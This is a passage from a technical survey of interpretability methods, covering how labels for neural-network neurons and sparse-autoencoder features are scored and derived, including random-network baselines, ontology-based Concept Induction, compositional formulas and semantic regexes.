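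The two correlation rows use the same formula on different inputs. The worse one uses 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. This sample differs in both size and composition, so the skew toward high activations may not explain the whole difference.

Even a recommended formula can give misleading scores on a bad sample. In the chess example, F1 on equal numbers of activating and other snippets would be 0.95 for "chess" and 0.97 for "games and sport". The sample must either follow natural frequencies or be weighted to match them, as in the importance sampling that made crowdworkers' ratings cheaper. An earlier version of that work, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), found that sampling by activation alone also did much better than random sampling, which is useful when no model can predict where the concept appears.

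Tests with generated text tend to err in the other direction. Researchers usually count the texts written from the label as showing the concept and all ordinary texts as lacking it, although some ordinary texts do show it. The annotations are therefore incomplete, and researchers tend to choose scores that missing annotations hardly affect. Such scores can't penalise a label for being too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using generated text only to measure label recall and using existing data to measure label precision.

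### The letter near the start of a word

Individual words are easier to test exhaustively than longer texts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, used the 168,964 tokens in Gemma 2 2B's vocabulary that consist only of English letters. They searched 36 sparse autoencoders for features that activate on tokens starting with a particular letter. For each letter of the alphabet, they considered the features active on at least 70% of its tokens and chose the one that activates on the fewest tokens overall.

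This feature matched the letter well in only 5% of the 936 combinations of autoencoder and letter. In 55%, it covered the letter's tokens but also many others. A typical feature of this kind activated on 97% of the tokens starting with the letter, but it activated on 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter has, so only about a third of them started with the letter. For example, the feature for "b" also activated on "getBean" and "listBox". The extra tokens often had the letter in second place, so Zhang and colleagues describe the feature's concept as roughly "the letter near the start".

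They then had Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model, describe each feature with a rule, based on 30 tokens that activate the feature and 30 that don't. They compared this rule with four simple descriptions, including "starts with the letter" and "contains the letter", and measured how well the tokens that fit each description matched the tokens that activate the feature.

On a held-out sample with equal numbers of tokens from each group, "contains the letter" had an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.73 for the model's rules and 0.56 for the letter itself. On the whole vocabulary, all five descriptions had an F1 of only 0.55 to 0.65. "Contains the letter" had a clear advantage on the sample because the sample included too few of the many tokens that contain the letter but don't activate the feature.

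Zhang and colleagues argue for scoring descriptions on the whole vocabulary, so that every token a description wrongly includes counts against it. A computer can check almost instantly which tokens contain a given letter. But the method counts each token once, so it doesn't reflect how often tokens appear in natural text. It also doesn't work for features that depend on context, because nobody can list all possible texts.

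For features in general, the study still used a balanced test. Claude Haiku found a rule for 79% of randomly chosen features, but only 26% of the features had a rule that passed on new tokens. Passing required a balanced accuracy of 0.75, which a rule could reach by accepting every activating token and half of the others. The non-activating tokens resembled the activating ones in length and frequency, which made the test harder, but some of the rules that passed may be far too broad.

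### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Another way to test a score is to apply it where there should be nothing to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the normal models with versions whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. As a control, they also gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that the vectors didn't identify the tokens.

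Llama 3.1 70B labelled and scored 100 features from each autoencoder. On the largest model, fuzzing scores were about as high for the randomised versions as for the trained one, and near chance for the control. The smallest models showed a clearer gap between the trained and randomised versions.

A random network still turns a given token into the same vector every time, and its layers preserve some of the differences between tokens. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that activates on one word, and a label naming that word may be completely correct.

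Heap and colleagues found that trained and random models had different features despite similar scores. They measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features there represent more abstract concepts, while features in random models tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens.

Whether this counts against the score's validity depends on how the score is used. A label describes which inputs activate a unit, so a correct label can deserve a high score even on a random network. But the score is not evidence that the network learned the concept or uses it. Heap and colleagues state that their result does not show that autoencoders fail to find meaningful features in trained models. High scores on random networks also don't make an individual label for a trained model more likely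 to be wrong.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder's training instead. In one baseline, the decoder's vectors stayed fixed at random values. In another, training could change these vectors, but their cosine similarity to their random starting values had to stay at 0.8 or higher. In a third, the encoder, which determines which inputs activate a feature, stayed fixed at random values.

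GPT-4o mini labelled 200 features from each autoencoder and tested each label on 50 activating and 50 non-activating sequences. In BatchTopK autoencoders, the labels averaged 0.88 accuracy with the partly restricted decoder and 0.90 after normal training. Some of the partly restricted decoder's features had labels about future deadlines or measurements, so they weren't limited to single words.

These vectors have more freedom than "close to random" suggests. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random vectors in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The restricted decoder could therefore learn a great deal, and its encoder was unrestricted.

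The fixed encoder is the more relevant baseline for labels, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. The detection score evidently falls when the activation patterns are random. It depends much less on whether the decoder's vectors are the ones normal training would find, as expected, since the test uses only the activations. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation rather than a judgment on sparse autoencoders.

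Random baselines can also help to choose between scores. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations, using bird photographs and everyday scenes. Scores that match features to annotated concepts were clearly lower for both baselines. One existing score hardly changed, and another was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. A score that isn't lower for the baselines can't show that training produced the features, but a lower baseline score doesn't show that the method distinguishes a slightly wrong label from a right one.

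### Whether the label or the unit is at fault

A low score may mean that the label is bad or that the unit has no simple description. Puri and colleagues try to separate these cases by combining purity with three other scores.

**Clarity** measures whether a language model can use the label to write text that activates the unit. It compares the activations on these texts, a_c, with activations on random natural texts, a_n:

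G = |2 · P(a_c > a_n) − 1|

G is 1 if the two groups are completely separate and 0 if a text from one group is as likely to have the higher activation as a text from the other.

**Responsiveness** uses the same formula, but both groups consist of natural texts, which a language model sorts by whether they express the concept. Purity uses the same texts but penalises unrelated ones near the top much more heavily. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 texts express the concept and rank just below 20 unrelated texts. Responsiveness is 0.96, because the concept texts still rank above nearly all the others, but purity is only 0.21.

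**Faithfulness** measures whether changing the unit's activation makes the model write about the concept. If R₀ is the share of continuations about the concept when the activation is set to zero, and R is the highest share at any other setting, faithfulness is (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀), or 0 if R is below R₀. Because R is the highest of several shares, some positive scores are likely by chance, so a small score is weak evidence for the label.

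Puri and colleagues illustrate how the pattern of scores can point to the cause:

| Feature | Pattern | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| 128, active on the expression "under someone's belt" and labelled "belt" | Low clarity, high responsiveness and purity | The label omits the context |
| 10647 | Low responsiveness and purity | The label is too broad |
| 7657, whose label describes its main concept | Low purity | The unit is polysemantic |

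The "belt" example also shows that a label can be too broad and still have high purity. This probably happened because the natural texts in the test included few belts outside the expression. Puri and colleagues choose these texts partly by activation, so the sample doesn't follow natural frequencies. The error showed up only on the generated texts, which presumably described ordinary belts.

Using several scores can prevent a bad selection. Puri and colleagues selected the 10% of published labels for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons that had the highest simulation scores. Clarity and responsiveness were only slightly better than for all the labels, and purity was worse, meaning that the selected neurons responded to more unrelated text.

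The diagnosis for a single unit is less certain, partly because a language model is used to judge which texts express the concept. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o mini, which matched the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o classified as unrelated to the concept but on only 79% of those it classified as clear examples. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that purity is barely reproducible when the examples change.

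Low purity can result from an incomplete label, because Puri and colleagues accept labels that list several unrelated meanings. If a neuron labelled "trains" has low purity, researchers can relabel it "trains or invertebrates" and test it again on new inputs. If purity rises and clarity stays high for both parts of the label, the old label was incomplete. If no reasonable wording raises purity, the neuron probably has no short description.

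## Labels derived by logic from an ontology

Dalal and colleagues got their label for neuron 1, "cross walk", by searching an ontology, a structured vocabulary that a computer can reason with. One part of an ontology contains general statements about classes, such as "every taxi is a car" and "every car is a vehicle". These statements form a class hierarchy, with narrow classes below broad ones. The other part contains statements about individual things, such as "image 17 contains a taxi". A program can combine the two parts and conclude that image 17 contains a vehicle, although nobody wrote this down. Logicians say that the ontology entails this conclusion.

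Description logics are formal languages for such statements, and OWL, the standard ontology language of the web, builds on them. They allow one to combine classes into a class expression, which stands for a set of things:

- ∃imageContains.Car stands for all images that contain at least one car.
- ∃imageContains.Car ⊓ ∃imageContains.Crosswalk stands for all images that contain both a car and a crosswalk.
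- With ⊔ ("or") instead of ⊓ ("and"), the expression would also cover images with only one of the two. The sign ¬ means "not".

A class expression has an exact meaning, but people can still misread it. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, take an expression of the form ∃imageContains.(Table ⊓ Bed) to mean that an image contains a table and a bed. By the standard rules, it means that the image contains an object that is both a table and a bed.

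### Concept Induction

Concept Induction works backwards from examples to a class expression. To label a hidden unit, it needs three inputs:

- P, the positive examples, which are inputs that activate the unit
- N, the negative examples, which are inputs that don't
- K, the background knowledge, which is an ontology that includes a list of the objects in each image

It searches for an expression E such that

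K ⊨ E(p) for every p in P, and K ⊭ E(q) for every q in N

where ⊨ means "entails" and ⊭ means "does not entail". Often no expression separates the two groups perfectly. The program then returns the best approximations, which Dalal and colleagues rank by coverage:

coverage(E) = (|Z₁| + |Z₂|) / |P ∪ N|

Z₁ is the set of positive examples for which K entails E, and Z₂ is the set of negative examples for which it doesn't. Coverage is therefore the accuracy of E on the examples.

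Suppose that three images activate a neuron strongly and three hardly activate it. The ontology states that cars and buses are vehicles.

| Image | Group | Objects in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | crosswalk, car |
| 2 | P | crosswalk, bus |
| 3 | P | crosswalk, car |
| 4 | N | bed, lamp |
| 5 | N | sofa, lamp |
| 6 | N | sink, mirror |

If the annotators listed everything, "crosswalk" fits all the positive images and none of the negative ones, so its coverage is (3 + 3)/6 = 1. "Vehicle" also has a coverage of 1, because the hierarchy classifies every car and bus as a vehicle. "Car" fits only two of the positive images, so its coverage is (2 + 3)/6 ≈ 0.83. If the program breaks ties alphabetically, the label is "crosswalk".

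Now suppose the annotators overlooked the crosswalk in image 3. K no longer entails that this image contains one, and the method treats whatever K does not entail as absent. The coverage of "crosswalk" drops to (2 + 3)/6 ≈ 0.83 while that of "vehicle" stays at 1, so "vehicle" becomes the label even though the neuron and the images have not changed.

### Fifty labels from a Wikipedia hierarchy

DL-Learner, an established program for Concept Induction, is too slow to label many neurons with a large ontology, because a single run can take over two hours and the task may require thousands of runs. Dalal and colleagues therefore chose ECII, a heuristic program that they describe as 10 to 100 times faster. However, *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* points out that ECII searches a more restricted set of expressions.

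The background knowledge was a hierarchy of about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia. To connect it to the network, the researchers matched the names of objects annotated in 1,370 ADE20K images to class names, accepting only exact matches. They then recorded the activations of the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer. Fourteen neurons never activated, and ECII produced labels for the other 50.

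Far fewer than 2 million classes could serve as labels, because a class can help to separate the images only if some annotated object belongs to it. Nearly all the labels name specific kinds of object, such as "saucepan" and "fire escape", and none names a broad class such as "furniture", so the hierarchy above the object names seems to have contributed little.

Coverage was at least 0.961 for every label, even those that later failed completely, probably because strongly activating images are rare. If P has 5 images and N has 1,000, an expression that fits no image has a coverage of 1,000/1,005 ≈ 0.995. "Paper towels, jar", the label for neuron 60, had a coverage of 0.999, but none of the 87 new images found with these words activated the neuron. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*,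 suggest the F-measure as a possible alternative. It would give an expression that fits no image a score of 0.

### Testing the labels on new images

Because coverage comes from the same images that produced the label, the researchers tested each label on pictures from Google Images. They used 80% of the pictures to decide whether to confirm the label and kept the rest for a statistical test. Twenty of the 50 labels reached the required 80% of activating pictures. For 19 of these 20, the Mann-Whitney test on the remaining pictures showed significantly higher activations for pictures found with the label than for pictures found with other labels. Some of the results on the remaining pictures are:

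| Neuron | Label | Label's own images that activate it | Other images that activate it | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cross walk | 91.5% | 28.9% | < 0.00001 |
| 16 | mountain, bushes | 100% | 25.4% | < 0.00001 |
| 41 | open fireplace, coffee table | 80.6% | 15.1% | < 0.00001 |
| 43 | central reservation | 97.5% | 85.4% | < 0.00001 |
| 0 | building | 81.0% | 73.4% | 0.0995 |

The label "building" failed. Its neuron, neuron 0, activates on most pictures, whether or not they come from a search for buildings. The label "central reservation" passed easily, even though its neuron activates on other images at a similarly high rate, because the test compares the strength of the activations. The average activation was 7.43 for central reservations and 3.71 for other pictures.

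In these tables, a neuron seems to count as activated whenever its activation is above zero. The captions give the threshold as at least 80% of the neuron's maximum, but that can't be right. The maximum for neuron 1 is 10.90, so its threshold would be 8.72. If 91.5% of the crosswalk pictures had reached it, their median activation would have been at least 8.72, but it was 4.13. Counting any activation above zero fits all 20 rows, since the median for other pictures is exactly zero where fewer than half of them activate the neuron, and above zero where more than half do. Confirmation therefore means that at least 80% of the label's pictures produce some activation, however weak.

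The 80% figure applies to the selection of positive examples, so the label comes from images with extreme activations, while the test accepts weak activations.

ECII also returns lower-ranked labels, and Dalal and colleagues tested the second and third for each neuron. They confirmed 14 second-ranked and 13 third-ranked labels, often for neurons whose first label had already been confirmed. Three neurons whose first label had failed gained a confirmed one, bringing the number of neurons with a confirmed label to 23. For example, only 65.6% of night-table pictures activated neuron 50, but 99.4% of pillow pictures did. Testing three labels per neuron also makes it more likely that one is confirmed by chance.

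Neuron 62 shows how much a label's test result can depend on the choice of word. Its first label, "sideboard", and its third, "buffet", had the same coverage, 0.991, but 21.0% of the sideboard pictures activated the neuron, compared with 83.6% of the buffet pictures. The equal coverage suggests that both words came from the same annotated pieces of furniture. If Google returned pictures of tables of food for "buffet", the test confirmed a different concept from the one ECII had found.

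### Comparison with CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4

In their 2024 work, Dalal and colleagues labelled the same network with two other methods. CLIP-Dissect, which matches words to images with the help of CLIP, chose from its usual list of 20,000 common English words. GPT-4 saw no images. It received the names of the objects in all the positive images and in one negative image per scene class. The prompt asked for three "classes of objects or general scenario" typical of the positive set, and the researchers used one of the three answers. They tested all labels in the same way:

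| | Concept Induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a confirmed label | 20 | 8 | 27 |
| Neurons whose label also passed the statistical test | 19 | 8 | 25 |
| Different labels among these | 18 | 5 | 14 |

GPT-4 did best by number of neurons, while Concept Induction did best by number of different labels. Dalal and colleagues emphasise the second count, arguing that repeated labels add no new insight. But several neurons may respond to the same thing, and labelling them all "bathroom" would then be correct. Repetition is a weakness only if the label misses real differences between the neurons.

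The published counts of distinct labels are 19, 5 and 12. The first should be 18, because two of the 19 neurons share the label "skyscraper". The third count omits "living room" and "urban street scene", each of which failed for one neuron but passed for others. One of those two failures is doubtful, because the table gives a z-score of −2.4 and a p-value of 0.164, but that z-score corresponds to a p-value of about 0.016, which would be significant.

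The candidate vocabulary explains much of the difference in labels. The network sorts images into scenes, so names of scenes are natural descriptions for its last hidden layer. GPT-4's prompt allowed them. Concept Induction could not produce them because the researchers had linked images to the ontology only through the objects they contained. For four neurons, the methods gave these labels, followed by the percentage of the label's own images and of other images that activated the neuron:

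| Neuron | Concept Induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cross walk (88.7 / 28.9) | restaurants (32.1 / 33.9) | street scene (92.1 / 29.9) |
| 41 | open fireplace, coffee table (88.5 / 16.4) | bedroom (65.0 / 34.4) | living room (95.1 / 41.6) |
| 48 | road (100 / 73.9) | bedroom (8.9 / 60.2) | urban street scene (99.4 / 55.1) |
| 62 | sideboard (21.0 / 29.7) | street (24.6 / 44.7) | dining room (95.0 / 44.1) |

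The vocabulary also affects the test, because the "other images" for each method are the pictures found with its own remaining labels. For the crosswalk neuron, Concept Induction's other images included central reservations, roads with cars and fire hydrants, all of which may show a street. The second percentages therefore can't be compared between columns. A fairer comparison would give all three methods the same list of candidates and test their labels on the same images.

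CLIP-Dissect's results are surprisingly poor. It labelled neuron 48 "bedroom", though every road picture activated this neuron and hardly any bedroom picture did. It had done much better on the output neurons of another scene classifier. Errors this large could come from how the researchers ran the method, so they are weak evidence about the method itself.

In a second comparison, the researchers tested whether the whole layer carries information about each concept. For every candidate label, confirmed or not, they trained a classifier on the 64 activations to tell pictures of the concept from other pictures. This is the usual way of finding a "concept activation vector", the direction in a layer that best separates a concept from everything else. They also tried a classifier with a curved boundary.

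| | Concept Induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts tested | 69 | 22 | 21 |
| Average accuracy, straight boundary | 91.5% | 91.6% | 87.6% |
| Average accuracy, curved boundary | 91.5% | 92.6% | 88.9% |

Concept Induction and CLIP-Dissect did not differ significantly. Because Concept Induction had more concepts, Dalal and colleagues also averaged its best 22, which gave about 96%. But the best 22 of 69 concepts will naturally have a higher average than 22 unselected ones.

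This comparison doesn't test labels of individual neurons. The classifier for "paper towels" reached 91.7%, although the label containing those words failed completely for its neuron. A control with randomly chosen nouns would have shown whether the layer scores as high as 91.5% for almost any object.

### Formulas over annotated concepts

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Mu and Andreas had already searched for logical labels, but without an ontology. They started from annotated concepts, as Network Dissection does, joined them with AND, OR and NOT, and looked for the formula whose mask has the highest IoU with the neuron's active region. A formula's mask is computed from the masks of its concepts, so the mask for "water AND NOT river" contains the water pixels that are not river pixels. The method also works on text, where the basic conditions are usually the presence of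 a certain word, according to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021).

Trying every formula quickly becomes impossible. With Network Dissection's 1,197 concepts, and with AND, OR or AND NOT at each step, there are about 15 billion ways to write a formula with three concepts. Mu and Andreas therefore used a beam search:

1. Compute the IoU of every single concept and keep the ten best.
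2. Extend each of the ten with every other concept and every operator.
3. Keep the ten best formulas, and repeat until they reach a maximum length that the researcher has set in advance.

For three concepts, this takes about 73,000 comparisons. But if neither "red" nor "car" is among the ten best single concepts, the search never tests "red AND car", however well it would fit.

Later work made the search more efficient. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) describes an algorithm that estimates the IoU of each extended formula, then computes the exact values starting with the highest estimate. It stops once the estimates fall below the IoU of the worst formula it has kept. Stopping early misses no better formula if the estimates are never too low. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) proves that its own estimate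 is never too low. The proof guarantees the best formula within the beam, which may not be the best overall.

That method also gives each range of activations its own formula. Moderate activations, which Dalal and colleagues' cut-offs exclude, can then get a label.

Longer formulas can describe neurons with several meanings. Suppose a neuron is active on 100 images, including 50 of the dataset's 60 train pictures and 40 of its 50 insect pictures. The label "train" has an IoU of 50/110 ≈ 0.45, while "train OR insect" has 90/120 = 0.75. The labels that ECII returned are all single classes or pairs joined by "and", with no "or", and "train AND insect" would match almost no images.

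The same flexibility makes it easy to add concepts that don't belong. Let I be the number of inputs in the intersection and U the number in the union. If a concept joined with OR adds a active inputs and b inactive ones, the IoU changes from I/U to (I + a)/(U + b), which is higher whenever a/b is greater than I/U. A concept that occurs in only two images would raise the IoU of "train OR insect" to 92/120 ≈ 0.77 if the neuron were active on both. At an IoU of 0.04, Network Dissection's minimum, a concept raises the IoU if it adds more than one active input for every 25 inactive ones. On the data used for the search, the best formula of up to three concepts always scores at least as high as the best single concept, so a higher score alone doesn't justify the extra length.

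Searching more candidates also increases the possible error of the estimated IoU. Under the bound that Yan and colleagues proved for choosing among labels, going from 1,197 concepts to 15 billion formulas multiplies this error by about 1.6. Roughly 2.5 times as many effective inputs would offset the increase. A more direct safeguard is to score the chosen formula on inputs not used in the search. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* notes that Mu and Andreas did not validate whether their explanations are grounded in the model.

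The annotations are also expensive. The image version needs a mask for every concept and mainly suits convolutional neurons, as *CoSy* (2024) points out. Dalal and colleagues' version of Concept Induction needs only a list of the objects in each image, but it can't use their positions.

### Whether such labels explain themselves

Dalal and colleagues argue that Concept Induction is inherently explainable because it reasons from stated knowledge, while CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4 explain one black box with another. This is an advantage when someone wants to trace a label's origin. In the crosswalk example with six images, a reader can list the images that count against "crosswalk", look at image 3 and find the missing annotation. GPT-4 could explain its reasoning, but nobody could be sure that the explanation matched what the model had computed.

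What one can inspect, however, is how the program got from the examples to the label. The derivation doesn't explain why the neuron activates, and it can be flawless when the label is wrong. Each input to it can introduce errors:

- **Annotations.** ADE20K's object lists are incomplete. Annotators also listed objects, so a neuron that responds to colours, contrasts or the direction of lines can only get the name of an object that tends to appear with them.
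- **Names.** An exact match of spelling doesn't guarantee the same meaning. The problem returns when a search engine has to find test images. A search for "edifice" returned pictures of a watch model of that name.
- **Cut-offs.** Dalal and colleagues call their limits of 80% and 20% ad hoc. In an early experiment they compared four other pairs of limits and found little difference, but the network was incompletely trained, and each label was a list drawn from the top 50 expressions. Such long lists could hide changes in the first label.
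- **Search.** ECII doesn't examine every expression, and its ranking depends on coverage, which hardly distinguishes good labels from useless ones when positive examples are rare.

The top 50 expressions are also less varied than a list of 50 might seem. For one neuron in the early version of Dalal and colleagues' work, they contained only 15 different words, including the closely related pairs "floor" and "flooring", and "window" and "windowpane".

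### Measured properties instead of object names

*Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* avoids object names. It studies a known weakness of image classifiers, which can often classify a plant picture correctly from a small patch of background. The researchers wanted to know what hidden neurons respond to in such patches, which measured 20 by 20 pixels and came from five positions in each image.

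A program computed 338 numbers for each patch, measuring properties such as edges, texture and brightness. The researchers divided the range of each number into intervals and made each interval a class in an ontology. A label might be, for example, that one measurement of striped texture lies between 0.105 and 0.150. A computer can check this on any new image without annotators or a search engine, which removes two major sources of error. But few people could tell by looking at a patch whether it fits the label.

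The study covers five datasets, four types of network and three depths, with 50 neurons from each layer. It uses DL-Learner instead of ECII and limits each run to 60 seconds. The researchers used 70% of the patches for the search and the other 30% for the test, but they set the intervals with all the patches. A label passed if patches that fit it had significantly higher activations than other patches (p < 0.05) and Cliff's delta was at least 0.33. Cliff's delta is the probability that a random fitting patch has a higher activation than a random other patch, minus the probability that it has a lower one. Without ties, a delta of 0.33 means that the fitting patch has the higher activation in about two-thirds of such pairs, so a label can pass and still have many exceptions.

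Of 105,000 combinations of a neuron and a family of measurements, 48,013 produced a testable label, and 13,164 of these labels passed. The published pass rate of 27.4% is for tested labels only, and the rate across all combinations is 12.5%. For the family that describes shapes, all 7,759 runs of DL-Learner that produced a label returned "Thing", the class that contains everything. Chance can't explain the overall result, because about 22,000 tests were significant at the 0.05 level and chance alone would produce about 2,400.

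The pass rate fell with depth, from an average of 40.2% in the middle layers to 26.9% in later ones and 12.0% in the deepest. It was highest for edges (64.5%) and for Gabor filters (60.9%), which measure striped patterns of a given width and direction. But the researchers tested both only in middle layers, so the effect of the measurement is hard to separate from that of depth. They tested Tamura features, which are measurements such as coarseness and contrast, at all three depths, and the pass rate for these also fell, from 55.2% to 46.6% and then to 33.6%.

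Deep neurons may respond to parts of plants or whole objects, which this ontology has no terms for, so the drop doesn't show that they are harder to interpret. The choice of vocabulary also relied on a black box, because a language model, Claude Sonnet, decided which families of measurements to test in which layers.

Networks that relied more on the background did not have a higher share of passing labels. The share was 19.2% for a cassava dataset, where the earlier study had found strong reliance on background patches, and 40.5% for a sugarcane dataset, where the reliance was moderate. A passing label establishes only that a neuron's activation is associated with some property of the patch. To test whether the network uses that property to choose a class, researchers would have to change the property and see whether the prediction changes, which the study leaves to future work.

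## Rule languages for language-model features and their value as a check

Formal labels suit text better than photographs, because a computer can check exactly whether a passage contains a certain word. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) designed a small formal language, inspired by regular expressions, for labelling the features of language models. They looked through thousands of features on Neuronpedia and added an element whenever they found a recurring pattern that the language could not yet express.

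### Symbols, lexemes and fields

A semantic regex has three kinds of building block:

- `[:symbol color:]` matches the exact string "color".
- `[:lexeme color:]` matches grammatical variants of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring".
- `[:field color:]` matches words related to it in meaning, such as "red" and "blue".

There are four ways to combine them:

- A context limits where a pattern applies. `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` matches the colour in "Green Party" but not in "green apple".
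- Patterns written side by side must follow each other in the text. `[:lexeme color:][:field color:]` matches "colored yellow".
- A vertical bar means "or". `[:symbol and:]|[:symbol or:]` matches either word.
- A question mark makes a part optional. `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` matches both "a red rose" and "a daisy".

One feature had the sentence label "reference to time, specifically indicating hours in the 'p.m.' format". This has at least three possible translations, which match different phrases:

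| Translation | "7:30 p.m." | "2 p.m." | "eight in the evening" | "the p.m. shift" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` | yes | yes | no | no |
| `@{:context evening:}([:field time:])` | yes | no | yes | no |
| `[:symbol p.m.:]` | yes | yes | no | yes |

The feature activates on times followed by "p.m.", so the translation in the top row is right. The sentence doesn't specify which translation is meant, and one person in Boggust and colleagues' user study took it to mean any time in the evening. Anyone who writes a formula has to choose one meaning, though they may choose the wrong one.

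### Accuracy, length and consistency

Boggust and colleagues compared semantic regexes with sentences from two existing prompts, one that lists tokens in a column and one that marks the activating words in running text. GPT-4o mini wrote all the labels and also scored them. The table gives the average scores for features of GPT-2 small, followed by those for two autoencoders of different sizes trained on Gemma 2 2B:

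| Score | Sentences, token column | Sentences, marked text | Semantic regexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.45 / 0.34 / 0.25 | 0.70 / 0.59 / 0.45 | 0.68 / 0.57 / 0.47 |
| Detection | 0.79 / 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.86 / 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.81 / 0.79 / 0.79 |
| Fuzzing | 0.80 / 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.88 / 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.83 / 0.77 / 0.79 |
| Responsiveness | 0.81 / 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.87 / 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.83 / 0.76 / 0.76 |
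| Purity | 0.71 / 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.78 / 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.66 / 0.58 / 0.59 |
| Faithfulness | 0.46 / 0.38 / 0.30 | 0.52 / 0.49 / 0.40 | 0.37 / 0.38 / 0.28 |

They conclude that semantic regexes are as accurate as natural language. That is fair for the token-column sentences, except on purity, but the marked-text sentences scored higher than the regexes in 17 of the 18 comparisons. A statistical test showed the regexes to be no more than 5% worse in only five of the 18, three of them for clarity.

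Part of the gap may come from the scorer. GPT-4o mini was trained on vast amounts of English but was given only a short description of the new language, and it sometimes misinterpreted an element. But using GPT-4o, a stronger model, did not close the gap in purity. The methods also differed in more than language, because the explainer was given 5 examples for the token column, 20 for marked text and 10 for semantic regexes.

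Semantic regexes are clearly shorter. Their median length was 41 characters, against 139 for the marked-text sentences and 55 for the token-column ones.

To measure consistency, Boggust and colleagues took five GPT-2 features per layer and generated five labels for each, each from a different random sample of activating text. Even semantic regexes gave identical labels only 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for token-column sentences and 0% for marked-text sentences. But this test counts "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers" as different labels, so long sentences are bound to score low even if their meaning never changes.

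In the user study, 24 AI experts read labels and wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. Their score was the highest activation on the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss. Participants did at least as well with semantic regexes as with sentence labels on 9 of 12 features. For a feature that activates on variants of "expected to", the sentence label included the detail that the phrase indicates anticipation. This led one participant to offer a sentence about the meaning of "expected to" as a near miss, and it activated the feature strongly. For a days-of-the-week feature, participants did better with the sentence label because it led them to write whole phrases, whereas with `[:field days of the week:]` they wrote single words such as "Monday".

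Only about six people saw each feature in each format. If the formats were equally good, one or the other would still do better on at least 9 of the 12 features about 15% of the time by chance. The researchers also picked features for which both labels were accurate, so the study measures how well people understand correct labels, not whether formal labels are more often correct.

### Rules from the weights of attention heads

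Semantic regexes still summarise examples of activating text. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to derive rules from the network itself. They studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring in information from earlier words. At each position in a text, a head gives a weight to that position and every earlier one, then adds up information from them in proportion to the weights.

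The researchers trained a separate autoencoder on the output of each head in GPT-2 small. They then expressed the activation of an output feature at position t through the features of the head's input:

activation = σ( Σᵢ aₜᵢ · Σₖ fₖ(xᵢ) · V(k) )

Here fₖ(xᵢ) is the activation of input feature k at position i, aₜᵢ is the weight that the head gives to position i, and σ turns negative values into zero. V(k), the value score, measures how much input feature k raises the output feature. The weight aₜᵢ depends on attention scores A(q, k), which measure how strongly a position with feature q attends to a position with feature k. Both scores follow from the network's parameters and the autoencoders' vectors:

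V(k) = dₖᵀ W_Vᵀ u and A(q, k) = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K dₖ

where d_q and dₖ are the vectors of the input features, u is the vector of the output feature, and the W's are the head's value, query and key matrices. The scores lead to three types of rule:

- **Skip-gram rules.** If V(k) and A(q, k) are both high, the output feature activates when q follows k at any distance. One feature in the first layer activates on "then" after an earlier "If".
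- **Absence rules.** If A(q, k) is high but V(k) is negative, k draws attention to itself without supporting the output feature. The feature then activates only if k is absent.
- **Counting rules.** If several words compete for attention, the result can depend on how often each occurs. One feature tends to activate more strongly when "games" appears several times.

A first-layer feature that normally activates at the end of web addresses shows how absence rules work. At "com", the head attends to "://", which has an attention score of 0.079 and a value score of 0.119. The token "twitter" has a higher attention score, 0.097, but a value score of −0.007. If these are the only two candidates and both input features have an activation of 1, the presence of "twitter" splits the head's attention almost evenly and reduces the total from 0.119 to 0.496 · 0.119 − 0.504 · 0.007 ≈ 0.055. Almost all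 of this drop comes from the attention lost by "://". An explainer that reads only the strongest examples would probably write "ends of web addresses" and miss the exception.

To extract rules, Friedman and colleagues took the 100 input features with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 features with the highest attention scores towards it. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs either by the product of the two scores or by each pair's effect on a small set of texts. The label is a list of skip-grams joined by "or".

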